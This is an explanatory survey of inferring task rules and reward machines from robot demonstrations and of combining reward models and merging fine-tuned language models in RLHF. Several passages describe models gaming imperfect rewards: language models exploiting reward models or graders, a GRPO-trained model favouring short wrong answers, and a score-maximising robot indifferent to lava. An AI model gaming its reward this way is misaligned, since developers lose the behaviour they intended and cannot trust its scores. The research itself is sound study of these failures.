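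In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the learner's guess required only that a delivery come sometime after each pickup. The learner asked the teacher whether a run with two pickups followed by one delivery was acceptable, and the answer "no" ruled out the guess.

The learner identified all 36 target rules in the study when it compared its guess with every other candidate, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions when any run was possible, and 2.5 in simulated environments that allowed only some runs. But the teacher was a program that never made mistakes, and the learner was given the size of the true formula to within one symbol.

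The guarantee requires the true rule to be among the candidates. Under it, two rules also count as the same if they differ only on runs that the environment does not allow. On a floor without lava, "recharge" and "recharge and avoid lava" accept the same possible runs, so no question about that floor can distinguish them. A learner that meets this standard could therefore still send the robot through lava on another floor.

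Recordings can also be wrong. If a sensor misses the moment when the robot enters water, the demonstrator seems to visit the drying tile for no reason. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for this by treating each recording as a set of possible runs and requiring the learned rule to fit at least one. With four colour readings at each of ten steps, there are 41 possible runs if at most one reading is wrong, and 821 if at most two are. Someone still has to specify the maximum number of errors and label the examples as good or bad.

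### Meaning without achievability

Joining two specifications with "and" preserves the meaning of each, but it does not guarantee that any run can satisfy both. Suppose one rule requires the robot to be on a charger at step ten, and another requires it to be on a drying tile at the same step. Two separate policies might each satisfy one of the rules with probability 0.9, but the probability of satisfying both rules in one run is zero.

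If a single policy satisfies each of two rules with probability 0.9, it breaks each rule in at most 10% of runs and so breaks at least one of them in at most 20%. It therefore satisfies both with probability at least 0.8, even if the failures never coincide. Engineers need to test one policy against all the rules, because there is no such bound when different policies satisfy different rules.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues checked that some runs satisfied their combined rule, and concluded that a robot maximising this specification must perform both tasks, even after changes such as removing a charger. That conclusion holds only if some run on the changed floor also satisfies the rule. If lava surrounds every remaining charger, all runs score 0. Driving into the lava then scores the same as staying parked, so a robot that only maximises its score has no reason to avoid the lava.

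A similar problem arises when success is possible but uncertain. Suppose one route reaches the charger in 90% of runs and ends in lava in the other 10%. A second route reaches it in 80% of runs and otherwise runs out of time without touching lava. The combined specification gives the first route an average score of 0.9 and the second 0.8, so the robot takes the first and enters lava in one run out of ten, even though "avoid lava" means the same thing in the combined specification as it did alone. To prevent this, a designer has to enforce the lava rule separately, for example with a shield, and maximise the chance of recharging while obeying that rule.

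Wrongly inferred rules can also be impossible to satisfy together. The false requirement to recharge one step after drying does little harm on its own, but if another rule requires a wet robot to wait three steps after leaving the drying tile, the robot cannot satisfy both. An implication becomes too permissive when its condition is too strict. Under "if the robot is wet, it must not recharge", an overly strict definition of "wet" would let some wet robots recharge.

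*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes similar limits for robots that translate spoken instructions into logic. A plan is correct only relative to the translated specification, the objects the robot matches to the specification's terms, and the actions in the robot's model. The robot must also carry out the plan successfully in the physical world.

### What the designer still supplies

In the five-demonstration experiment, the researchers gave the learner the four relevant features (water, lava, chargers and drying tiles), the rule about lava and the grammar for the rest. The learner's achievement was to work out how to combine "blue", "brown" and "yellow" over time, but it could not have inferred a rule about a feature it did not have. For example, colour readings alone would not reveal that the robot had to avoid recharging when its battery was hot.

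A designer may not need demonstrations if a rule is short enough to say aloud. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes tools that accept formulas, structured English or on-screen drawings, and recent systems that use language models to translate ordinary sentences. Demonstrations are more useful when people can perform a task but would forget to mention one of its requirements.

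Researchers often argue that a learned formula has another advantage over a learned reward, which is that people can read it and catch mistakes. *STL* (2023) objects that work making this claim usually generates the formulas without testing whether people can use them to judge a robot's plan. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports a multi-year study of people's misconceptions about linear temporal logic, one of the most common logics for such rules. Even the drying rule is easy to misread. Someone might think it requires the robot to recharge, or that visiting the drying tile before the water is enough. Roy and Huang's learner shows people example runs instead, so they don't have to read the formula.

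### Success without degrees

A specification gives the same score to a robot that touches lava and one that reaches the charger a second too late. It also gives the same score to a smooth route and a wasteful one. This is why the scores are simple to combine, but designers often care about these differences.

Watanabe and colleagues' probabilities restore some of these differences, because runs that resemble common demonstrations score higher. But the probabilities do not measure only preference. In one of their examples, a step across empty water has probability 0.8, so each extra empty step lowers a run's score by 20%, even if the demonstrators did not mind the delay.

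Reintroducing degrees of success also reintroduces some of the problems with combination. Suppose a robot starts by going to X or Y, each with probability 0.5. From X, the demonstrators' preferences give one unsafe continuation 50% and two safe ones 30% and 20%. From Y, all the continuations are safe, and the most popular has 40%. The best safe run through X scores 0.15, and the best run through Y scores 0.2. If an engineer adds a safety rule that deletes the unsafe continuation, the remaining probabilities at X must again add up to 1, so 30% becomes 60%. The best run through X then scores 0.3, and the robot prefers it to the run through Y.

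In the five-demonstration example, adding the safety rule after learning produced an average error in the probabilities about 22 times as large as building it into the learning process did. Both methods excluded every unsafe run, so both kept the yes-or-no safety guarantee.

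## Recovering the memory of a patrol task from behaviour

With a specification, a whole run either passes or fails, which suits tasks that end. But a security robot that must repeatedly visit rooms A, B, C and D in order never finishes. For such a task, a designer can write a reward machine, which gives rewards along the way. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) worked out how to infer the machine from an expert's behaviour, without seeing any rewards.

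### A machine with four states

The robot patrols a floor of 16 tiles divided into four rooms. The reward machine has one state for each room the robot may have to visit next.

| Machine state | Room that advances it | New state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A next | A | B next | 0 |
| B next | B | C next | 0 |
| C next | C | D next | 0 |
| D next | D | A next | 1 |

Entering any other room leaves the state unchanged and earns nothing. After A, B and C, the machine is in the state "D next", so entering D earns 1. If the robot goes straight from A to D, entering D earns 0. A reward based on both the robot's position and the machine's state can distinguish these two cases, which is impossible with position alone.

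Pairing the 16 tiles with the four machine states gives 64 combined states. If the robot takes action a on tile s while the machine is in state u, the probability of reaching tile s′ with the machine in state u′ is

T(s′|s,a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

L(s′) is the label of the new tile (its room), and δ gives the machine's next state, as in the table. The dynamics and the reward now depend only on the combined state, so the task is Markovian again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes the machine as holding just enough memory to make the task Markovian. If the machine is known, the robot can also learn faster by using each move to update its Q-values for every machine state. For example, entering room D counts as a reward of 1 in the state "D next" and 0 in the other three.

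*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* showed that robots can also learn the reward machine from rewards they receive while exploring. Corazza and colleagues extended this approach to noisy rewards, such as the changing market price of ore. Demonstrations usually contain no rewards, so the expert's choices are the only evidence.

### Same tile, different behaviour

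The expert knows the machine's state, but the learner sees only where the expert goes. Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert follows the entropy model, with action probabilities that depend on both the tile and the machine state. If the expert's action probabilities on the same tile differ after two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each.

Suppose the expert is on a tile in room B. It tends to head for C if it has visited A and then B, but for D if it has visited A, B and C and then returned to B. The histories AB and ABCB must therefore lead to different machine states. However, two different states can produce the same behaviour, so matching behaviour does not show that two histories lead to the same state.

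The learner gives these pairs of histories to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of constraints. For each state i, label k and state j, one variable records whether k moves the machine from i to j. Each pair of state and label must lead to exactly one next state. With four states and four rooms, that allows 4¹⁶ machines, or more than four billion.

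To turn a pair of histories into a constraint, write the machine's state as a list with a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. The starting state is e₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), and each label k has a matrix M_k that moves the 1 to its next position. The pair above then requires that

M_B M_A e₁ and M_B M_C M_B M_A e₁ have their 1s in different positions

In the true machine, these lists are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The learner starts with a one-state machine and adds a state whenever the solver finds no solution, so it ends with the smallest machine that fits. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the combined states then supplies the rewards.

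Only that last step requires the transition probabilities and an expert who is optimal under the entropy model. A suboptimal demonstrator can still reveal the machine's transitions, as long as its choices depend on the past only through the machine's state.

### How much history is enough

A longer history might always reveal another difference, so the learner needs to know when it can stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to know the expert's behaviour after every history of up to

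number of tiles × (maximum number of machine states)²

steps. For the patrol, that is 16 × 4² = 256.

The proof runs the true machine and a candidate side by side. With 16 tiles and four states in each machine, there are 256 combinations of tile and states. A history longer than 256 steps must reach some combination twice. Cutting out the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter history that ends on the same tile with both machines in the same states. So if two long histories expose a mistake in the candidate, two histories of at most 256 steps also expose it.

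In the experiment, six steps were enough. The solver found six machines, which were the true machine with its three other states renamed in every possible way. When the researchers also gave the solver the assumption that staying in a room has no further effect on the machine, the number of constraints fell from 168,341 to 7,264 and the result stayed the same. When they added a hallway between the rooms, the learner needed nine steps, because the robot took longer to reach each stage.

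### Learning from a limited number of recordings

These results assume that the learner knows the expert's exact action probabilities. Recordings provide only frequencies, which can differ by chance even when the machine is in the same state. The learner therefore uses a pair of histories only if the difference is large enough. With four actions and n visits to the same tile after each history, the chance of a mistaken distinction is at most about

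28 × exp(−nd²/8)

where d is the sum of the absolute differences between the action frequencies. Keeping this below 5% takes 51 visits after each history if d is 1, and 1,266 if d is 0.2. An expert whose behaviour barely changes between stages is therefore much harder to learn from.

Shehab and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot must arrange three blocks in three configurations in order. With 1,000 demonstrations, 24 machines fitted the evidence. With 5,000, four remained: the true machine and one wrong machine, each with two possible namings. The wrong machine differed from the true one in a single transition, which sent it back a stage, and ruling it out took a million demonstrations.

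Some mistaken distinctions remain, and even one can leave the solver without a solution. In a test with a simulated robot arm that touched three targets in order, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs were mistaken, and no machine satisfied every constraint. A solver that satisfies as many constraints as possible then found two machines, not counting renamed versions. The same two were left when the researchers used the true machine to remove the mistaken pairs.

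The method also recovered a machine with two states from 200 recordings of thirsty mice in a dark maze. In the first state the mouse looks for water, and in the second it explores or goes home. This agrees with earlier studies of the mice, but the machine predicts individual choices poorly. Its predicted policy was 2.66 away from the measured one, hardly better than the 2.97 for choosing at random.

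### Distinctions that behaviour does not reveal

The learner can recover the true machine only up to what Shehab and colleagues call policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same behaviour after every history that can occur there.

In one block-stacking task, the robot must build two configurations in order and avoid a third. Success earns 1 on every later step, while the forbidden configuration earns 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. After either success or failure, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The true machine has four states, but the learner found a three-state machine that fitted equally well.

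Success and failure could share a final state if the machine gave its reward at a different time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100, so the machine could instead give 100 at the moment of success and nothing afterwards. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives reward machines separate accepting and rejecting states, for success and for unrecoverable failure, but it may be impossible to tell which is which from behaviour alone.

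This matters if an engineer uses the machine's state to decide what the robot does next. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines separate end states for success and failure, so a robot could start its next job after a success and call for help after a failure. With the three-state machine, the robot could not choose between these actions from the state alone.

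A new environment can also allow events that were impossible in the old one. Suppose the patrol should restart if the robot enters D before C, but a locked door made that order impossible during the demonstrations. The solver still has to assign a transition to this event, and the demonstrations don't show which one is right. If the robot moves to a building without that door, it may follow the wrong rule.

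### Learning the labels too

In the 2025 experiments, the learner was given the room each tile belonged to. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), the learner receives only the tiles the expert visits, and infers the room labels and the reward machine together. The same limit of 256 steps applies to the patrol. With histories of up to nine steps, the learner recovered both the rooms and the machine, apart from their names.

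Those histories produced 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, so the researchers gave the solver only a sample of the pairs. They also developed a version that chooses which longer histories to ask about. It looks for two histories that lead to the same state in half of the remaining candidates and to different states in the other half. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the learner can eliminate the candidates in which they lead to the same state, but if the expert behaves the same way, it can't eliminate either half.

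This version began with all histories of up to six steps, which left 1,152 candidates. By 13 steps, it had found the true machine and labels in 96.6% of 30 trials. Choosing histories at random still left an average of 378 candidates. The active method also took about half as long as using every history of up to nine steps and needed far less memory.

The learner can choose which histories to query but not the environment, so it still cannot discover what the expert would do after an event that never happens on that floor. The method also assumes access to the expert's exact action probabilities after any history the learner queries.

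### Finding the missing experiment

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, study a related problem in which the environment itself depends on history. They ask whether recordings made under a fixed policy can ever distinguish two proposed models. Suppose a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. One model predicts that the delays continue into that period, and another that they don't. No number of the planner's records can show which model is right, because no shipment takes the route in the period when their predictions differ.

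Visiting every state is not enough either. In one of their examples, a signal points left or right at random, and only one of two models stores it in memory. If the robot only waits, both models predict the same observations, even though the stored memory takes both of its possible values. If the robot runs to the end of the corridor, the model with memory predicts a second signal that always matches the first, while the other predicts a match half the time. Ten matches in a row would favour the model with memory by a factor of 1,024, and a single mismatch would rule it out.

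Murjani and Patel's algorithm runs both models side by side and searches for a reachable situation in which they predict different results for an action the policy takes. If there is none, no amount of data from that policy can tell the models apart. Repeating the search with additional actions allowed can identify an experiment that would distinguish them. The search time grows in proportion to the number of combined states.

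In a corridor where the experiment required a particular sequence of eight actions, five designed runs typically favoured the true model by about 1,000 to 1, compared with only about 1.15 to 1 for five random runs. In four simpler environments, random exploration did about as well as the designed experiments. The method compares two specific models, so it can't show whether a third explanation also fits.

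### Running two machines together

To combine two known reward machines, engineers keep track of both states. Each new label updates both machines:

(u₁, u₂) → (δ₁(u₁, label), δ₂(u₂, label))

If the patrol robot must also dry off before recharging, a second machine can track this with three states: dry, wet, and "has recharged while wet". Together, the machines have 4 × 3 = 12 states, and pairing these with 16 tiles gives 192 combinations. Ten machines with four states each would have more than a million joint states, although a robot may be unable to reach many of them.

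This combination preserves each machine's memory exactly, because neither machine affects the other's transitions. It does not determine how to combine their rewards, so the problems with penalty sizes and differing discount factors seen in the lava and work-and-play examples remain.

Inferred machines add further uncertainty. If the evidence leaves two possible machines for each of two tasks, there are four possible combinations. Combining tasks may also make rare events common. In the block-stacking experiment, 5,000 demonstrations contained too little evidence about one transition to rule out a wrong machine. If a second task often interrupts the stacking and triggers that transition, a robot using that machine will keep repeating a stage it has already completed.

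Adding the inferred rewards is safer. If two inferred machines exactly reproduce their experts' behaviour after every possible history, the earlier guarantee for sums of learned rewards also applies to the combined states. It still requires known scales, unchanged dynamics and a shared discount factor. The guarantee holds even if the machines have merged states such as success and failure, but it does not cover starting a new task when a machine reaches a particular state.

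### Goals without a deadline

A robot with the right machine still has to learn how to act in an unfamiliar environment. The patrol machine uses discounted rewards, for which standard algorithms can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after a limited number of samples. Designers can instead use linear temporal logic to write goals with no deadline, such as "eventually reach the charger" or "never touch lava", and have the robot maximise its chance of meeting them.

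Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that this change removes the guarantee. They use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard, which requires an algorithm to come within ε of the best possible success rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They showed that an algorithm can meet this standard for a temporal-logic goal in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run has succeeded.

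Suppose a robot has two buttons. One opens a door to the charger with probability p, and the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing happens and the robot can press again. Always pressing the right button eventually succeeds with probability 1, and always pressing the wrong one never succeeds. Until something opens, the robot can only guess which button is which. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

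log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if p is 0.1, 161 if p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number chosen in advance is always enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 presses and p is one in a million, it succeeds at most 0.01% of the time even with the right button, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Discounting has a similar effect because it gives little value to distant successes.

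The same two-button example shows that "never fall through the trapdoor" is just as hard to learn. The limit applies whether a designer wrote the rule or a learner inferred it from demonstrations. It does not apply to specifications for runs of fixed length, such as those in the five-demonstration experiment, or to a planner that already knows the transition probabilities.

### Ways round the limit

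Replacing the goal with a discounted reward restores the guarantee but can change the best policy. Suppose one route always reaches the charger after 100 steps, and another reaches it after one step half the time and otherwise fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route scores 0.37 and the risky one 0.50. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no general translation into discounted rewards avoids this problem.

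The designer can also supply more information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier algorithms that require the designer to know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability of any possible transition. In the button example, knowing that p is at least 0.01 would limit how long the robot has to experiment. Letting the robot sample any action in any state is not enough on its own, because Yang and colleagues' proof also covers that case.

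Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability instead. At stage k, it assumes every possible transition has probability at least 1/2ᵏ. It then collects enough data that, if the assumption is true, it comes within 1/2ᵏ of the best success rate with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

Suppose the true smallest probability is 0.01, and the best simple policy succeeds 0.001 more often than the next best. The assumption becomes true at stage 7, when the guess falls to about 0.008. From stage 10, the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the policies, so a stage that meets its target must produce an optimal policy. The chance that at least one stage from then on misses its target is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + …, or about 0.2%.

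The algorithm therefore eventually settles on optimal policies with probability 1. But the robot knows neither the smallest probability nor the gap between the policies, so it can't tell when it has reached stage 10.

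## Language models: combined reward models and merged fine-tuned models

Developers of language models also choose between demonstrating a task and scoring attempts at it. They can fine-tune a model on example answers, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. They can ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict the choices. Or they can write a grader, such as a program that checks a calculation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually combines the first two methods. As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, developers first fine-tune the model on example answers and then train it to get higher scores from the reward model.

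A reward model only approximates what people want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a language model trained too hard against a reward model may find high-scoring answers that people do not prefer, much as models game written graders. Developers who want several qualities at once must also combine several imperfect scores, or several separately trained models.

### Adding helpfulness to harmlessness

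Most reward models assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the learned score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points means 88%. The scale of each reward therefore reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the quality matters.

Developers can train a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found that such mixed models often did worse than models trained on one goal. Neurons that promoted one goal often suppressed the other. Separate reward models avoid this interference, but developers then have to combine their scores.

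The common method is a weighted sum, which lets a very helpful answer make up for being harmful. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead call an answer "good" on a quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. They subtract the reference's score from each reward, apply log σ, and then add the results:

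u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ)

The scores below are already relative to the reference answers.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Transformed sum | Chance that both are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | 4 | −2 | 2 | −2.15 | 12% |
| Fairly good on both | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.63 | 53% |

The plain sums tie, but the transformed sum clearly favours the second answer. The reason for the logarithm lies in how RLHF trains the model. Training maximises the average score u minus γ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, π₀. The best policy for that objective is

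π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(u(x,y)/γ)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. If γ is 1 and u is the logarithm of the chance that an answer is good, then exp(u) is that chance. The trained model therefore favours each answer in proportion to how likely people are to find it good. The chance that an answer is good on both counts is the product of the two separate chances, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

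Multiplying the chances is correct only if the two judgements about a given answer are independent. Suppose half of all people find an answer helpful and half find it harmless. If the judgements are independent, 25% find it both, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models cannot determine the true figure, because each one contains information about only one quality.

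A constant added to the score of every answer to one prompt cannot be determined from human comparisons. As with learned rewards for robots, this constant is harmless in a plain sum but can change the result of a log-sigmoid. Subtracting a reference answer's score from every score removes it.

The transformed sum still permits trade-offs. Suppose a refusal scores −5 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a harmful answer scores 5 and −3. The transformed sums are −5.70 and −3.06, so with γ = 1 training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer over the refusal by about 14. Both answers are unlikely to be good on both counts, but the method favors the harmful one because its chance is higher. As with the lava rule, putting harmlessness first requires a separate constraint.

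### Testing the transformed sum

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They compared their sum of rewards with the best of several weighted sums. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, rated it above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

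The transformed sum won more often than the weighted sum, however far the model had moved from its starting point. With the weighted sum, results eventually got worse as training moved the model further away. The transformed sum also did better when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with picking the best of up to 191 answers, so the benefit did not come only from more stable training. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference did worse than using the raw score.

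The larger reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it would probably reproduce any mistakes in them. A better rule for combining scores cannot help if the model never produces an answer that scores well on both objectives. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), a model stayed safe on safety-related prompts largely by being unhelpful, and more than 30% of its answers got the lowest helpfulness score. Generating more answers per prompt, up to 64, did not raise the safety-helpfulness ceiling.

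### Thresholds instead of fixed weights

Another approach is to stop rewarding a quality once the model's output has enough of it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One was METEOR, a hand-designed formula that measures word overlap with a human reply. The other was a learned classifier that checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When the researchers maximised either reward alone, an independent measure of quality rose at first and then fell.

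They called the turning point a "proxy point" and used it as a target. During training, each reward's weight rises when its score is below the target and falls when the score is above it. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down. The model otherwise stays as close as possible to its starting point. This method did better than fixed weights when both had ten preliminary runs for tuning, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

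The two rewards were correlated, so the best pair of targets differed from the two turning points found separately. How far each reward can be trusted alone therefore does not determine how far they can be trusted together. Finding the right targets also required the true objective, for which the researchers substituted an average of other text measures. Under simplifying assumptions, the theory they cite guarantees only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches a solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method with a convergence guarantee for the final policy, which is the one developers would use.

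Thresholds can also limit harm. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score at or below zero. Like other limits on averages, this one can still allow occasional serious failures.

Safe RLHF also does not guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit. Chittepu and colleagues add a final test on prompts held back from training. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost and release the model only if the bound is no higher than zero. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and a 10% risk of error, a model passes only if its measured average is about −0.1 or lower. In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and the same 10% risk, every model passed and none was over the limit. If the true chance of releasing a model over the limit were 10%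 per trial, 30 trials would produce no such model about 4% of the time.

On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the method's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. It judged them more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. But the guarantee concerns the learned cost and assumes that users send the same kinds of prompt as in training. The guarantee is also weakened because Chittepu and colleagues learn the cost from comparisons alone. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the cost of harmful answers and lower the cost of harmless ones, which helps make zero the boundary between them. Without those terms, adding a constant to every cost leaves the comparisons unchanged, so they do not determine which cost separates safe answers from harmful ones.

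A limit on average cost also allows trade-offs within individual prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proves that the constrained problem reduces to finding a single number, λ. The best policy then favours answers with a high net reward, r − λc, where r is helpfulness and c is cost. This is again a weighted sum, with the weight chosen to meet the limit on average. If λ is 2, an answer with a helpfulness of 10 and a cost of 3 has a net reward of 4, while a safe answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of −1 has a net reward of 3. The model therefore favours the harmful answer, and safe answers to other prompts keep the average cost within the limit.

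### Adding written graders

Written graders have clear scales, but adding their scores can still cause problems. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm, the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces the answer.

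Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that standardising the summed reward erases useful differences. Suppose two answers are each given two checks, and the first answer fails both. The standardised scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer passes one check or both. GDPO standardises each check separately before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer passes both. Multiplying one reward by ten then has no effect, so GDPO also removes the problem of arbitrary scales. However, no theorem links the new sum to what the developer wanted.

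They tested it by training DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and the other on the length of the response. These are the results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
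| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both algorithms first learned to write short answers, which was easier than getting them right. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect on AIME. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. A short wrong answer then scores 0, rather than scoring 1 like a long correct answer.

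Even with the condition, a model that maximises the total reward can still give up accuracy for brevity. If short attempts are correct 50% of the time, they average 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, while long attempts that are correct 90% of the time average only 0.9. Liu and colleagues' claim that the condition forces the model to maximise the more important reward first is therefore somewhat too strong.

Raising a reward's weight can reduce the quality it is meant to promote. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce diagrams of business processes. When correct syntax made up 60% of the reward, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662 because training collapsed into a narrow range of mostly invalid outputs. Qwen responded partly to the weights, while Llama did not respond as intended.

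*AlphaAlign* (2025) applies a similar idea of priority to safety. It combines a rule-based safety reward with a helpfulness reward that is never negative for safe answers, so a safe answer is not penalized for being unhelpful.

### One reply or a whole conversation

Chittepu and colleagues note that RLHF traditionally treats a complete reply as a single action with a single reward. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, people saw the start of a conversation and compared two versions of the assistant's last reply. The reward model can therefore take earlier messages into account, for example by penalising a reply that gives away the ending of a film when the user asked in the first message not to hear it.

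A reward model trained on comparisons of replies does not score what a reply leads to. Suppose an assistant promises to keep everything the user says secret, and three messages later the user describes a plan to hurt someone. The assistant must now break its promise or stay silent about the danger. The mistake was making the promise, but people comparing replies at that point could not see what would follow. This resembles the ramp between lava and water, where each step looked acceptable until no acceptable step remained.

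Small risks also add up over a conversation, as they do over a chain of robot skills. A 1% chance of revealing a secret in each reply becomes a 39% chance over 50 replies. Rules about a whole conversation therefore require either a reward that scores the whole conversation or a record of relevant events combined with training that counts later consequences. Improving how scores for separate replies are added does not provide either of these.

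### Averaging the parameters of two models

Developers can also leave the rewards separate and combine the finished models. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If two models started from the same parameters and then trained on different rewards, a developer can merge them by averaging:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed merging fine-tuned models as an alternative to training on weighted sums of rewards. For two rewards, two training runs are enough, because the developer can then choose any trade-off by changing the merging weight λ. In tests with LLaMA-7b, merged models traded off two qualities of a summary about as well as models trained on many different weighted sums. On a measure of distance from an ideal trade-off, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for weighted-sum training on news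 summaries, and 1.176 against 1.186 on summaries of Reddit posts.

Averaging two models' parameters can give a different result from averaging their outputs. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. It multiplies the input by 4 whether a = b = 2 or a = b = −2, but averaging those two settings gives a = b = 0, and the network then always outputs zero. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually have parameters close enough to avoid such extreme failures.

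Rame and colleagues assume that a merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the separate models' scores. They prove this approximately, and only for a simplified setting, and otherwise support it with experiments. Even if the assumption holds, it does not guarantee that merging preserves safety. If one model gives harmless answers 90% of the time and the other 20%, an equal merge could give them only 55% of the time. They also show that for any weighted sum of the rewards, some merge is the best available model, but this result assumes that merging already produces every best trade-off. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that merging reduces training but does not resolve conflicts between rewards.

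### When refusal survives but judgement does not

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary merging preserves two safety skills. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse harmful prompts written to get round its safeguards. They then merged the two copies with equal weight.

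| Model | Harm grades correct | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

TIES discards small changes to the parameters and keeps the larger ones when changes conflict. DARE-TIES also drops some changes at random. A fourth method gave almost the same results as the plain average. Every merged model kept most of its ability to refuse, but none could grade harm, a loss that a developer who tested only refusal would have missed.

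The assumption behind rewarded soups fails here. The two separate models graded 38.9% of prompts correctly on average, but the model merged by plain averaging graded only 12.7% correctly. On refusal, the merged model did much better than the assumption requires, scoring 81.1% against the separate models' average of 44.4%.

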